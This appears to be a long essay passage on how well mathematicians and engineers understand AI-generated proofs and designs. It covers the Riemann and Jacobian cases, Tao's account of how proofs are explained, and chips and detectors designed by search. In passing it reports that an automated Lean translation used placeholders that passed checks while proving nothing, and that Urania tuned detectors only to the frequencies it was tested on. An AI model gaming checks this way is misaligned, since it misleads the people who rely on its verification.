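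Rubinstein also directed three AI systems in writing a 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and works through the simplest case in full. It then reduces the inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, none of which it proves outright. McBurnett lists two shorter accounts that had appeared by 30 November. One is Rubinstein's 45-page outline of the shortened proof. The other is a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University, drafted by Claude, which states exactly which steps are taken on trust. At the end of November, a reader could therefore follow the argument down to a definite list of claims, but had to rely on Lean for those claims.

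McBurnett quotes a remark that Buzzard made shortly after the release: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". The guides have since narrowed down what is missing, but the remark still seems fair for the central estimate. Within ten days of the release, the company Axiom had extended the method to whole families of other number systems, assuming three published theorems. If a person had done this unaided, it would pass the test of reuse. But Axiom develops AI provers, and if its system did most of the work, the extension shows that the method is reusable but not that any person can reuse it.

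On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proposed proof of the generalised hypothesis, written without AI. Vakil said that the mathematician Brian Conrad had been looking closely at it for months and that it was "so far looking good". About eight hours later, Torres reports, Vakil added that several readers had found problems with the help of AI models. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their coding agents then translated the proof into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument rests on a step equivalent to the hypothesis. Masullo's proof was readable but wrong, and people can now explain why it fails, though they cannot yet explain why Alpöge's works.

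### Length does not measure understanding

Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is nearly as long as the original Riemann code. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how a team of Claude agents wrote about 13 million lines in eleven days in August 2026, proving 29,511 theorems along the way. The only mathematics the human staff wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. Presumably nobody has read all of this code either.

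But number theorists already knew the argument. Buzzard explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the code follows a 1995 account of Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor's original proof, rather than the more modern version Buzzard had been formalising. People who knew the proof could therefore find their way around the code. During the run, a human reviewer pointed out that one part used Barry Mazur's 1977 argument rather than his 1978 one. Claude reread the statements it had proved and agreed. Nobody could make such a comparison for the central estimate of the Riemann proof, because it had no earlier version.

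An even longer Lean library, of 240 million lines, confirms the Riemann hypothesis for all zeros up to a height of 10⁸. That result was never in doubt, as theHigherGeometer (2026) remarked on Mastodon a week before Alpöge's announcement. McCune's proof about groups is only thirty lines long but still baffling. The number of lines is a fair guide to how long a proof will take to check, but understanding it depends much more on whether someone already has the idea that the lines carry out.

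### How AI proofs differ from Euclid's

A proof's length may still be related to AI's habit of rebuilding results from foundations. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* measured this habit on all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. The researchers asked three models to prove each proposition using only Euclid's definitions, his assumptions and the earlier propositions. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the full set three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. The researchers did not show the models Euclid's proofs, though these were surely in the training data.

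For each proposition, the researchers measured how much two proofs' citations overlap by dividing the number of sources both cite by the number that at least one cites. Two proofs that each cite four sources and share two would score 2/6, or 0.33. The average score was about 0.68 between runs of Opus and 0.37 between Opus and Euclid, whose proofs came from Thomas Heath's English translation. Roughly 40% of Opus's citations were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13% of Euclid's. Opus's proofs were also longer, averaging 568 words to Euclid's 314.

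Euclid proves Proposition 5.18 by contradiction from three earlier propositions, whereas the AI proof builds the result from the definition of proportion. The models mostly did not find new routes like this one, though. About 68% of Opus's proofs followed Euclid's path with more or fewer steps spelled out, and 27% took a different path. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions barely changed its citations.

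The higher figure, 0.68, compares a model with itself, which makes the contrast with 0.37 less striking. The researchers report that different models also resemble each other more than they resemble Euclid, which is better evidence of a shared style. But they had only one human author to compare with, and two human authors might also differ a good deal. Proofs built from the ground up are plausibly harder to learn from, since readers have to recognise familiar results in pieces, but the researchers did not test any readers.

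### From a first proof to a textbook

Terence Tao warned in August 2026, three months before Alpöge's announcement, that mathematicians might soon face a verified proof of a major result that no human could explain. *Mathematics in the age of AI* describes five stages in the life of a proof. Someone generates the proof, it is verified, and it is written up for others to read. The community then digests and accepts it, and finally the result takes a canonical form in textbooks, with "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao's standard for community acceptance requires other mathematicians to work the result into their own research as well as rely on it.

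Tao expects a bottleneck at each stage of this process. AI systems will generate proofs faster than anyone can verify them, and verified proofs will accumulate faster than readable accounts of them. Readable papers will arrive faster than volunteer referees can review them, and more results will be published than the community can put into definitive form.

The bottleneck is verification for some proofs and exposition for others. An online database of problems posed by Paul Erdős already holds dozens of AI-generated proofs, and experts have not offered to vouch for many of them. Some submitters say they are not qualified to do so themselves. The Riemann proof was verified in a day but still needs exposition. For shorter proofs, that may not take long. In a trial that Tao describes, experts refereed AI solutions to ten unpublished research problems for correctness and quality of writing, and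 seven of the problems received at least one solution that needed minor revisions at most.

Tao's complaint that some AI proofs read too smoothly is based on how people learn from papers. When human authors find a step difficult, they tend to leave traces, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. Tao's example is a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he covered in frustrated notes when he was young. By struggling through such papers, he came to understand how Bourgain thought. This is one exceptional reader's experience, and weaker students may have given up. It is still a good reason to judge an explanation by what readers can do afterwards rather than by how smoothly it reads.

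Problem-solving and understanding used to advance together, so mathematicians could reward solutions and expect understanding as well. Tao fears that AI will separate them. In an open letter in September 2026, twenty-five Fields Medal winners similarly called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. The proxy worked because a person who solved a hard problem usually had an idea to pass on, but the Riemann code arrived before anyone could pass on an idea from it.

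Tao thinks canonical form is the stage where AI can help least. The shortened Riemann proof is some evidence against this, because removing unnecessary material is part of finding the right proof, and the shortening took five days. But deciding which form is best for other people to build on takes longer, even in formal libraries. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn that a rush to formalise everything could do lasting damage. Anthropic says its Fermat code is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept.

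Tao also proposes, as a rule of thumb for now, that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would count a proof as incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even if a computer has verified it. By this standard, Alpöge's proof was incomplete when he released it. Alpöge might not object, since he plans to write it up properly and give talks once the argument is simpler.

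## Case histories of AI discoveries in mathematics that people later explained

Four months before the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Claude refuted another famous conjecture, using three polynomials that fit on three lines. Mathematicians explained most of the result within days.

### The Jacobian conjecture and its counterexample

A polynomial map sends each point to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in the old ones. In the plane, for example, the map (x, y) → (x + y², y) moves each point sideways by y². The polynomial map (x, y) → (x − y², y) undoes it.

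The Jacobian determinant of a map, computed from its partial derivatives, measures how much the map stretches volumes near each point. Wherever the determinant is not zero, the map is invertible nearby, so neighbouring points go to different places. The sliding map's determinant is 1 everywhere. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a polynomial map must have a polynomial inverse if its determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. The Jacobian conjecture is that it must. Over the complex numbers, a polynomial that is never zero must be constant, so the conjecture means that any polynomial map that is invertible near every point is invertible as a whole.

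On 19 July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge used the model Claude Fable 5 and that it was at work during the football World Cup final. The map F has these three components:

- F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0).

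A map that sends three points to the same point cannot have an inverse. Anyone can check the points by hand. At the second one, xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, and F₁ is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. On 20 July, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed the determinant and the three points with the proof assistant Isabelle (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026). They also confirmed that the conjecture fails in every higher dimension, because one can add coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. The two-dimensional case remains open.

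### Why the map looked like a miracle

Checking the map does not show how anyone could have found it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao (2026) estimated how unlikely the map looks by counting coefficients. The Jacobian determinant of three general degree-seven polynomials in three variables has degree up to 18, with 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term. All of these must be zero, but the map has only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 for each polynomial.

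A closer count makes the cancellation much less surprising. Only F₁ has degree seven, while F₂ has degree six and F₃ degree four. The determinant therefore has degree at most 14, so 679 of its coefficients must cancel, and the map has 239 coefficients to adjust. The map also has a symmetry: multiplying x by a nonzero number λ, dividing y by λ and dividing z by λ² multiplies the three outputs by 1/λ², 1/λ and λ. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Phuong showed that three conditions allow exactly the 16 terms in the map: this symmetry, the absence of z² and higher powers of z, and a requirement on the terms of highest degree. Under the first two conditions, the determinant can have at most 18 terms besides the constant. A system of 18 equations in 16 unknowns would still usually have no solution, but it is much smaller than one of 1,329 equations in 360 unknowns.

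Knowing the map's symmetry makes it look far less improbable, but the symmetry does not explain why the last 18 terms cancel or why three points should meet.

### Tao's explanation

Tao posted an explanation two days after the announcement, crediting an earlier geometric one on X. Tao's post builds the map out of multiplication of polynomials:

1. Take a linear form L = as + bt and a quadratic form Q = cs² + dst + et². Their product is a cubic form with coefficients ac, ad + bc, ae + bd and be. A typical cubic has three different linear factors, and any one of them can serve as L while the other two make up Q. Three different pairs therefore give the same cubic.
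2. Doubling L and halving Q leaves the product unchanged, so each factorisation comes in infinitely many versions. To keep just one, fix the *resultant* a²e − abd + b²c at 1. The resultant is zero exactly when L and Q share a root. Multiplying L by λ and dividing Q by λ multiplies the resultant by λ, so only one version of each factorisation has resultant 1.
3. Multiplication is now invertible near every pair. If the cubic changes slightly, its roots move slightly. The root of L lies apart from the roots of Q, so there is no doubt which of the moved roots belongs to L.
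4. The pairs have five coefficients and satisfy one equation, so they form a four-dimensional space. Unfortunately this space is not equivalent to ordinary four-dimensional space, as a counterexample would require. Tao therefore takes a three-dimensional slice, keeping only the pairs whose product has 1 as its coefficient of s²t. This adds the equation ad + bc = 1.
5. The slice does turn out to be equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, and multiplication on it is Alpöge's map.

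The last step needs a calculation. If a is not zero, then b and c can take any values, and the two equations determine d and e. If a is zero, the equations become b²c = 1 and bc = 1, which force b and c to equal 1 and leave d and e free. Either way, each value of a gives a flat plane. The planes still have to fit together smoothly at a = 0. To see that they do, multiply ad + bc = 1 by b and use the resultant equation to replace b²c, which gives

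b = 1 + a(2bd − ae).

If y = 2bd − ae, then b = 1 + ay, even when a is zero. Similar algebra gives c = 1 − (3/2)ay + a²z, where z is another polynomial in the five coefficients. It also gives d and e as polynomials in a, y and z. So a, y and z serve as ordinary coordinates for the slice. In these coordinates, the three coefficients of the cubic that can still vary are Alpöge's three polynomials, apart from their order and some constant factors.

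Tao writes that he does "not have a completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for why the slice works out so well. There are three types of slice, depending on whether the cubic expression that defines the slice has three different roots, a double root or a triple root. Only the slices with a double root are equivalent to ordinary space. Tao's calculation replaces 1,329 surprising cancellations with one surprising coincidence, which is that b²c = 1 and bc = 1 have a single common solution, although two equations of those degrees can have up to six.

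### Points that escape to infinity

Because the map comes from factorising cubics, a person can work out how many points land on any target without solving for them. For the target (u₁, u₂, u₃), write down the cubic

(u₃/2)s³ + s²t + (u₂/2)st² + u₁t³.

According to *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (Mboya, Mboya and Kinyanjui, 2026), the points that land on a target correspond exactly to the linear factors that occur once in the target's cubic. The target (−1/4, 0, 0) gives t(s − t/2)(s + t/2), so three points land there. The target (0, 0, 0) gives s²t, in which only t occurs once, so only one point lands there. The target (1/3, 2, 2/3) gives (s + t)³/3, in which no factor occurs once, so no point lands there.

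By the symmetry, the points (λ, −3/(2λ), 13/(2λ²)), (−λ, 3/(2λ), 13/(2λ²)) and (0, 0, −1/(4λ²)) all map to (−1/(4λ²), 0, 0) for any nonzero λ. As λ grows, this target and the third point both approach (0, 0, 0), but the first two points go to infinity in opposite directions along x.

The conjecture fails because of these escapes. A nonzero determinant prevents two points from merging but doesn't prevent a point from going to infinity. If no point could escape, the map would cover complex space in complete layers. That space has no holes for several layers to wind around, so there could be only one layer, and the map would be invertible.

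*Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) presents a different picture, which David Speyer gave on 23 July. Two tangent lines to a parabola pass through any point outside it. The curve behind Alpöge's map has a cusp, and three of its tangents pass through a typical point of the plane. The map that takes a tangent line and a position γ along it to the corresponding point is therefore three-to-one. Its determinant is 2γ, which is zero on the curve, where two of the tangents merge. A further change of variables cancels the factor γ, and the points that would have merged on the curve go to infinity instead.

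This picture helps explain why such a map exists, but some luck is still needed because the change of variables involves dividing by polynomials, and the divisions must leave no remainder. Gao solves the resulting conditions in each example without assuming that they always have a solution.

### A derivation without AI

Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the Jacobian Conjecture since 1985, learned of the map from a former student within hours. In his September paper, *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026), he set out to find the map by elementary steps and without AI.

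The starting point was that F₃ factorises as x(2 − 3xy − x²z). If a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, none of its components can factorise in this way. Anyone who knows that rule can therefore see immediately that Alpöge's map has no polynomial inverse, without finding three points that the map sends to the same point. Another former student, Stefan Maubach, pointed this out by telephone on 20 July.

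Van den Essen looked for the simplest map with such a component. The polynomial x + x²y can be factorised, and its partial derivatives are never all zero, as a constant determinant requires. In two dimensions it cannot be part of a counterexample, because Arne Magnus proved in 1955 that the conjecture holds whenever one component has prime degree, and this one has degree 3. So van den Essen added a term to get x + x²y + x³z, and supposed that the other two components contain z only to the first power:

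- F₁ = a + bz
- F₂ = c + dz

Here a, b, c and d are unknown polynomials in x and y, so the determinant is quadratic in z. The coefficient of z² vanishes if b = u³ and d = xu² for some polynomial u. The coefficient of z suggests trying u = 1 + λxy, and after some further choices the remaining conditions lead to 9λ² + 12λ + 4 = 0. The only solution is λ = −2/3, which gives a determinant of −1/9. Multiplying the coordinates by suitable constants then gives Alpöge's map.

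The derivation uses little more than partial derivatives and school algebra, yet nobody found it in 87 years. Van den Essen already knew the answer and made the simplest choice at each point, but a person without the answer could not know which simple choices would lead anywhere. Even van den Essen at first thought that extending x + x²y to a counterexample in three dimensions was too much to hope for. The paper shows that a specialist can rebuild the map unaided, but it would be weak evidence that a specialist would have discovered it.

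It also explains less than Tao's account. A reader who follows van den Essen's equations knows that the determinant is constant and that the map has no inverse, but not why the map sends three points to the same point.

### The counterexample on the four tests

Mathematicians can explain why the map is invertible near every point and why it usually sends three points to the same point. They can prove that the right slice is ordinary space, but they can't fully explain why.

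Researchers can also predict the effects of many changes. Fixing the resultant at 5 instead of 1 would give essentially the same map, since multiplying L by 5 and dividing Q by 5 converts one version into the other. Fixing it at 0 would ruin the construction, because L and Q would share a root and the third step would fail. In Speyer's picture, each extra degree in the polynomial that describes the curve adds one tangent line through a typical point, so a successful new construction with a polynomial one degree higher would send one more point to each typical target.

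The day after Alpöge's announcement, Gallagher posted counterexamples that send any chosen number of points, three or more, to a typical target. Gao later built examples in four and five dimensions and proved that they are not simply Alpöge's or Gallagher's maps with spare coordinates added.

The evidence for reuse is weaker. *An Explicit Characteristic-2 Counterexample to the Separable Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) uses the same factorisation of a cubic to refute a version of the conjecture for number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0, but this problem is closely related to the original. The two-dimensional conjecture would be a harder test, and the new constructions do not apply to it.

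Tao used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm calculations. Gao says that the main idea was his own, but that Claude Fable 5 helped with the proofs and the writing, and that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped with later checks. Only van den Essen's work therefore shows clearly what a mathematician can do without AI. Still, Tao's argument is short enough to check line by line by hand, so readers can understand it without relying on a machine.

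Several things seem to have helped people explain the map quickly. It has only 16 terms, few enough to rearrange on paper. Its symmetry let them ignore most of the possible terms. Its parts belong to classical algebra, so an expert who saw the resultant of a linear and a quadratic form would already know what it does.

### The unit distance problem

An earlier case had no such compact formula. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that a general-purpose model had disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements with more such pairs than it allowed. This account draws mainly on *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026), an essay that argues for public funding of mathematics.

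The model's construction uses class field towers, a part of algebraic number theory developed for quite different purposes. In a companion paper published the same day, nine mathematicians, including Noga Alon, Timothy Gowers and Will Sawin, verified the argument and put it into terms familiar to mathematicians. According to Park, the nine said that human experts had to discuss, simplify and improve the proof before others in the field could absorb it.

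The companion paper came out on the day of the announcement, so the nine must have seen the proof beforehand. The delay between the proof and its explanation was therefore longer than the publication dates show. The case is still good evidence that they understood the proof, because they improved the argument, which they could not have done by only checking its steps. Sawin also published a separate paper that month with an explicit lower bound on the number of pairs.

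The proof was harder to check with software than by hand. Park describes one attempt to translate it into Lean automatically. Lean's library lacked the necessary number theory, so the system filled the gap with placeholders that passed Lean's checks but proved nothing. Another team completed a translation, but only by assuming the two deepest theorems from class field theory. The nine could rely on a theory that number theorists had spent a century developing, even though nobody had yet translated that theory into a form software could check. People can therefore explain a proof before it is formally verified. The Riemann proof, by contrast, was formally checked in full long before anyone could explain its central estimate.

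### Two thirds of the zeta zeros

In August 2026, three months before the Riemann proof, an AI system wrote the explanation itself. *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Claude, 2026) proves that at least two thirds of the zeros in the strip are simple and lie on its middle line. A zero is *simple* if the function's derivative is not also zero there. The previous record was 5/12.

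The new argument extends one Hugh Montgomery published in 1973, which assumed the Riemann hypothesis. Let N be the number of zeros in some range of heights, counting a zero m times if the function vanishes there m times. Montgomery used the primes to show that the sum of m² over the different zeros is at most about 4N/3. The quantity 2m − m² is 1 for a simple zero, 0 for a double zero and negative for anything higher. Its sum over the different zeros is therefore at most the number of simple zeros, which must be at least about 2N − 4N/3 = 2N/3.

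The calculation with primes does not need the Riemann hypothesis. Montgomery assumed it only to ensure that every zero contributes positively to a certain sum, which zeros off the line may not do. Claude instead collected the contributions in a large symmetric matrix. Such a matrix has positive and negative directions, according to the signs of its eigenvalues. A zero on the line contributes one positive direction, while a pair of zeros off the line contributes one positive and one negative. By Sylvester's law of inertia, a theorem of linear algebra, combining the pairs cannot produce more positive directions than there are pairs, so each pair accounts for two zeros but adds at most one positive direction.

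The primes determine the sum of this matrix's diagonal entries, which is about N, and the sum of the squares of all its entries, which is about 4N/3. Claude's inequality combines these sums with the count of directions to show that the number of simple zeros on the line is at least 4N − 2N − 4N/3, which is again 2N/3.

People could understand this proof quickly because they already knew most of it. Goldston and Suriajaya had recently identified the failure of positivity as the remaining obstacle and asked what would follow if someone could remove it. Ralph Furman and Alpöge rederived Claude's argument independently, so they could do more than follow its steps. The paper also explains what the method cannot do, which a proof checker does not show. The information the method uses is also available for some related functions that do have zeros off the line, so that information alone cannot prove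 the Riemann hypothesis.

Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) records a run of three hours and 34 minutes on the night of 3 August, in which a Claude agent reached an earlier version of the result, with one half in place of two thirds. Another instance of Claude had told the agent to bound the number of zeros off the line by counting negative directions. After fifty minutes the agent concluded that this count was zero in every range it could compute. An hour and a half later, after about 37 minutes of almost no output, it wrote out an argument that counted positive directions instead. The agent also listed ways it might be wrong, with "Too strong to be new" as the first item.

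The record omits the model's private reasoning, so nobody can see what prompted the change of direction. The missing 37 minutes can be compared to Kekulé's dream about the structure of benzene. Claude also wrote the notes that explain the record afterward. But a reader can understand why counting positive directions works without the private reasoning or the notes. The paper was ready about a week after the first result.

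The theorem soon became redundant, because once the Riemann hypothesis was proved, Montgomery's 1973 argument gave the same two thirds directly. Still, a mathematician who wants to learn from Claude's work on the zeta function may do better to study the August paper than the far stronger result that replaced it.

### Results that people have explained only in part

Some short results take longer to understand. Tao only partly understands a counterexample to the HRT conjecture. According to the conjecture, if a nonzero function is shifted in time and frequency by any finite number of different amounts, the resulting functions are always linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a sum of multiples of the others.

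In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm that an AI model had produced and that they had verified, simplified and clarified. It finds a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point of a network. Because the discovery and the explanation appeared together, readers can infer little from the publication date about how hard the algorithm was to explain.

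Schemes for multiplying matrices are small and symmetric, like Alpöge's map, but have been harder to explain. The usual way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, and applying his method recursively multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49. In 2022 Google DeepMind's system AlphaTensor found a scheme with 47, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. In 2025 DeepMind's later system AlphaEvolve found one with 48 that uses complex numbers. Anyone can verify such a scheme by multiplying out the brackets.

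People soon built on both systems' results. Within days of AlphaTensor's publication, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer transformed its scheme for 5 × 5 matrices, again where 1 + 1 = 0, and cut the number of multiplications from 96 to 95. After AlphaEvolve's discovery, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic used symmetries of the 48-step scheme to find a version that needs no complex numbers. With the help of computers, these mathematicians passed the test of building a variant, but they did so by altering the machine's scheme, which is different from deriving the number 48 from an idea.

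Although a person discovered Strassen's scheme, it also lacked a simple explanation for a long time. Joshua Grochow and Cristopher Moore were still looking for one in 2017, and found an explanation that uses the symmetry of a triangle. They had only seven products to explain. With 48 products, there are many more ways to group the terms, and people looking for a pattern lack the kind of century-old theory that the nine mathematicians could consult for the unit distance proof.

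## Case histories of chips, circuits and instruments designed by search

Engineers can find a piece of metal designed by search as puzzling as a scheme with 48 products, even though they usually have a complete theory to consult. Maxwell's equations determine what any piece of metal does to a radio signal, and a computer can solve them for almost any shape.

### Wireless chips made of metal tiles

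A radio chip contains transistors and, between them, shaped pieces of metal that filter signals and pass them from one stage to the next. Engineers normally choose these shapes from a few textbook forms, such as coils and straight lines, and then adjust the dimensions. In *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives* (2024), Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues at Princeton describe a method that can produce nearly any shape. It divides the available area into small square tiles, and a program decides which tiles to fill with metal.

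An area of 18 by 18 tiles allows 2³²⁴ patterns, too many for any program to try them all, and accurate simulation is too slow to run on every candidate. The group therefore trained a neural network on simulated patterns to estimate how much of a signal a new pattern will let through and how much it will reflect. An evolutionary search scores candidates with these estimates and produces a design in minutes. Engineers then check that design with a full simulation, and build and measure some of the chips.

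The chips work. *K-TRAIL* (2026), which describes a related method, cites an amplifier from Sengupta's group whose maximum output power stays within a factor of two of its peak from 30 to 94 gigahertz. Another team used the same kind of search to design part of a gallium nitride amplifier, and measured about 14 watts of output and 74% efficiency at 2.9 gigahertz.

When Princeton publicised the work, Sengupta said that humans "cannot really understand" the shapes. This was partly intentional. In *Deep Learning Aided Modelling and Inverse Design for Multi-Port Antennas*, Karahan, Shao and Sengupta set out to find non-intuitive designs because these might outperform textbook ones.

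The remark is true only in a limited sense. Engineers know the physics, and they can simulate any pattern and see where the currents flow. But each simulation shows only how one pattern behaves. Engineers lack a description at a level between the single tile and the circuit's overall response, which would identify one clump of metal as a capacitor and another strip as an inductor. Without it, they cannot predict what removing a tile will do or know where to look when a chip misses its specification.

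Less than two years later, Sengupta helped to test whether a language model could supply such a description. In *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, Zhou and Sengupta (2026) gave 22 patterns, written out as text, to Claude Opus 5.5 without any tools, so it had no calculator or simulator. For each pattern, the model had to propose an *equivalent circuit*, a diagram of ordinary components that would behave in the same way, and use it to predict the response from 20 to 100 gigahertz. Eight of the patterns came from an evolutionary search, five were random, and the rest were simple lines and loops.

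The model traced the main connections correctly in every pattern. It described each of the eight evolved patterns as mostly a chain of familiar parts. For instance, it described one as a ladder of components that lowers the impedance in steps, followed by an inductor. Evolved patterns may therefore be fairly conventional, although they look random.

The numerical predictions were rougher. Engineers plot the reflection from a device as a point in a disc of radius 1, and for the evolved patterns the model's points were on average 0.30 away from the simulated ones. Always guessing the centre would have given an error of 0.76. Much of the model's error arose because it consistently placed features about 16% too low in frequency. Multiplying its frequencies by 1.19 reduced the average error to 0.08 over most of the range, though Zhou and Sengupta chose that factor using the same eight patterns.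 The model was worst at identifying the frequency each pattern was designed for, which it got roughly right for only three of the eight.

Zhou and Sengupta then gave the model seven evolved designs that had missed their specifications. For each design, it could change up to twelve tiles and run five simulations. It improved all seven and brought five within specification. In one design, the model identified a metal plate connected only to ground. By changing two tiles, it disconnected the plate from ground and connected it to the signal path to add capacitance. It predicted that this would reduce the loss from 0.80 to 0.42 decibels, and the simulation gave 0.46.

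This is good evidence that the equivalent circuits describe something real, especially as the first edit improved every design before the model had feedback on its changes. The success rate of five in seven is harder to interpret because nobody tried random changes or an ordinary search with the same budget. Nobody tested whether engineers make better predictions and repairs with the circuit diagram than without it, either. That experiment would be cheap to prepare, since each reading cost about two dollars.

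### A circuit that used its own silicon

In the 1990s Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved a circuit that is much harder to explain, because it relies on effects that do not appear in a normal circuit diagram. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells can be rewired by loading new settings. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes how the search scored each candidate by loading it onto a real chip and measuring what it did, without simulation.

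The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. According to Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021), it could do so after thousands of generations, without a clock or any external components. This is surprising because a cell responds within nanoseconds, while each high half-cycle of the 1 kHz tone lasts half a millisecond, roughly a hundred thousand times as long. An engineer would normally time the tone by counting clock ticks.

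The search could use a block of 100 cells. To find out which ones the circuit needed, analysts fixed cells at a constant value and checked whether it still worked. It worked without about two thirds of them. But a few of the cells it needed had no wired path to the rest of the working circuit, so they must have influenced it in some other way, perhaps through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling between neighbours.

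The circuit also depended on its temperature and its position on the chip. It worked over the range of about ten degrees Celsius that the chip had experienced during evolution, and failed as the temperature moved further outside it. When Thompson loaded the same settings into a different part of the same chip, performance dropped by about 7%. Another hundred generations were enough to adapt the circuits to the new position.

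In 1999 Thompson and Paul Layzell published a detailed laboratory analysis of the circuit. They found that while the input is high, the feedback loops are switched off and nothing in the circuit seems to be active. Yet within about 200 nanoseconds after the input goes low, the output depends on how long the input was high. They could explain much of the circuit's logic, but not how it stored that length of time. Some slow analogue property of the silicon presumably stored it.

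Thompson's circuit passed its test, which was to separate two tones on one chip in one room. A tone detector meant for manufacture would also have to work on other chips and at other temperatures, but the score did not include this. Thompson later evolved circuits on several chips at once, held at different temperatures, so that only designs that worked on all of them scored well. This corrected the requirement but did not explain how the first circuit worked, and it depended on someone thinking to test for temperature and variation between chips.

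### AlphaChip and the choice of baseline

Researchers disagree over whether Google's AlphaChip produces better designs than the alternatives at all. A chip can contain hundreds of large blocks called macros, mostly memory, which engineers must place before a program fills in the millions of smaller cells. AlphaChip is a learned system that places the macros one at a time. During training, it receives a score based on estimated wire length and how crowded the layout is.

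In 2021 Google researchers reported in Nature that their reinforcement learning system for chip placement could produce layouts in under six hours that matched or beat those of human engineers in power, performance and area. An earlier version of the work, *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), compared the system with RePlAce, an academic placement program, and with layouts that a production team had refined over several weeks using a commercial tool. It also compared the system with *simulated annealing*, a decades-old search method that makes random changes and keeps the improvements, along with some harmful changes early on to avoid getting stuck.

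Critics led by researchers at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the system and found that simulated annealing did better. Google replied that the critics had left out pre-training, in which the system first trains on other chips, and had used too little computing power. *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) adds that Google had released all the code for its learning method, and that another team at Google had reproduced the Nature results twice, first with the original code and then with code the team wrote itself. These reproductions support Google's account of how well the method performs. They are weaker evidence that it beats the best alternative, because that also depends on how much effort has gone into improving the alternative.

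*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), a paper by critics of AlphaChip, was revised after Google released a pre-trained model in August 2024. The revised version tests AlphaChip both starting from that model and trained from scratch. It also improves simulated annealing by running many searches in parallel and periodically replacing the weaker ones with copies of the stronger, an idea from 1994. Simulated annealing still produced better layouts with much less computing, including in a test with 532 macros. That test is relevant because Google had pointed to its production use of AlphaChip on blocks with more than 500 macros.

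Nature investigated the original paper and let it stand in 2024 with an addendum. The dispute has been hard to settle because the two sides' best evidence comes from different chips. Google's comes from processors it has manufactured, but outsiders cannot rerun the comparisons because the designs are confidential. The critics used designs that others can test, but a model pre-trained on Google's chips may be less suited to those designs, so both sides could be right about the chips they tested.

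People can partly explain AlphaChip's layouts. The pre-trained system tends to leave a space in the middle for the small cells, which shortens the wires. This explanation cannot settle the dispute over whether AlphaChip's layouts are better than those from simulated annealing, because a layout can be easy to understand and still be worse.

### Gravitational-wave detectors

Physicists have had more success explaining a set of designs for gravitational-wave detectors. The LIGO detectors send laser light down two perpendicular four-kilometre arms and compare the returning beams. A passing gravitational wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023, published in Physical Review X in 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari searched for better layouts of lasers and mirrors.

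Urania, a program that designs gravitational-wave detectors, started with a grid of beam splitters surrounded by mirrors. A three-by-three grid has 187 adjustable numbers, and a five-by-five grid has 463. Making a mirror completely transparent effectively removes it, so changing the numbers can change the layout. Urania adjusted a thousand designs in parallel and used about 1.5 million processor-hours. In simulation, at least 50 of the layouts it found outperform Voyager, a planned successor to the current LIGO detectors.

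Krenn and colleagues made the comparison fairer by first tuning Voyager separately for each kind of signal. For low-frequency signals from early black holes, their best layout was up to 9.5 times as sensitive as the original Voyager but only 2.2 times as sensitive as the tuned version. They also had to score each design at 100 or more frequencies, because with fewer, Urania produced detectors that were extremely sensitive only at the frequencies tested.

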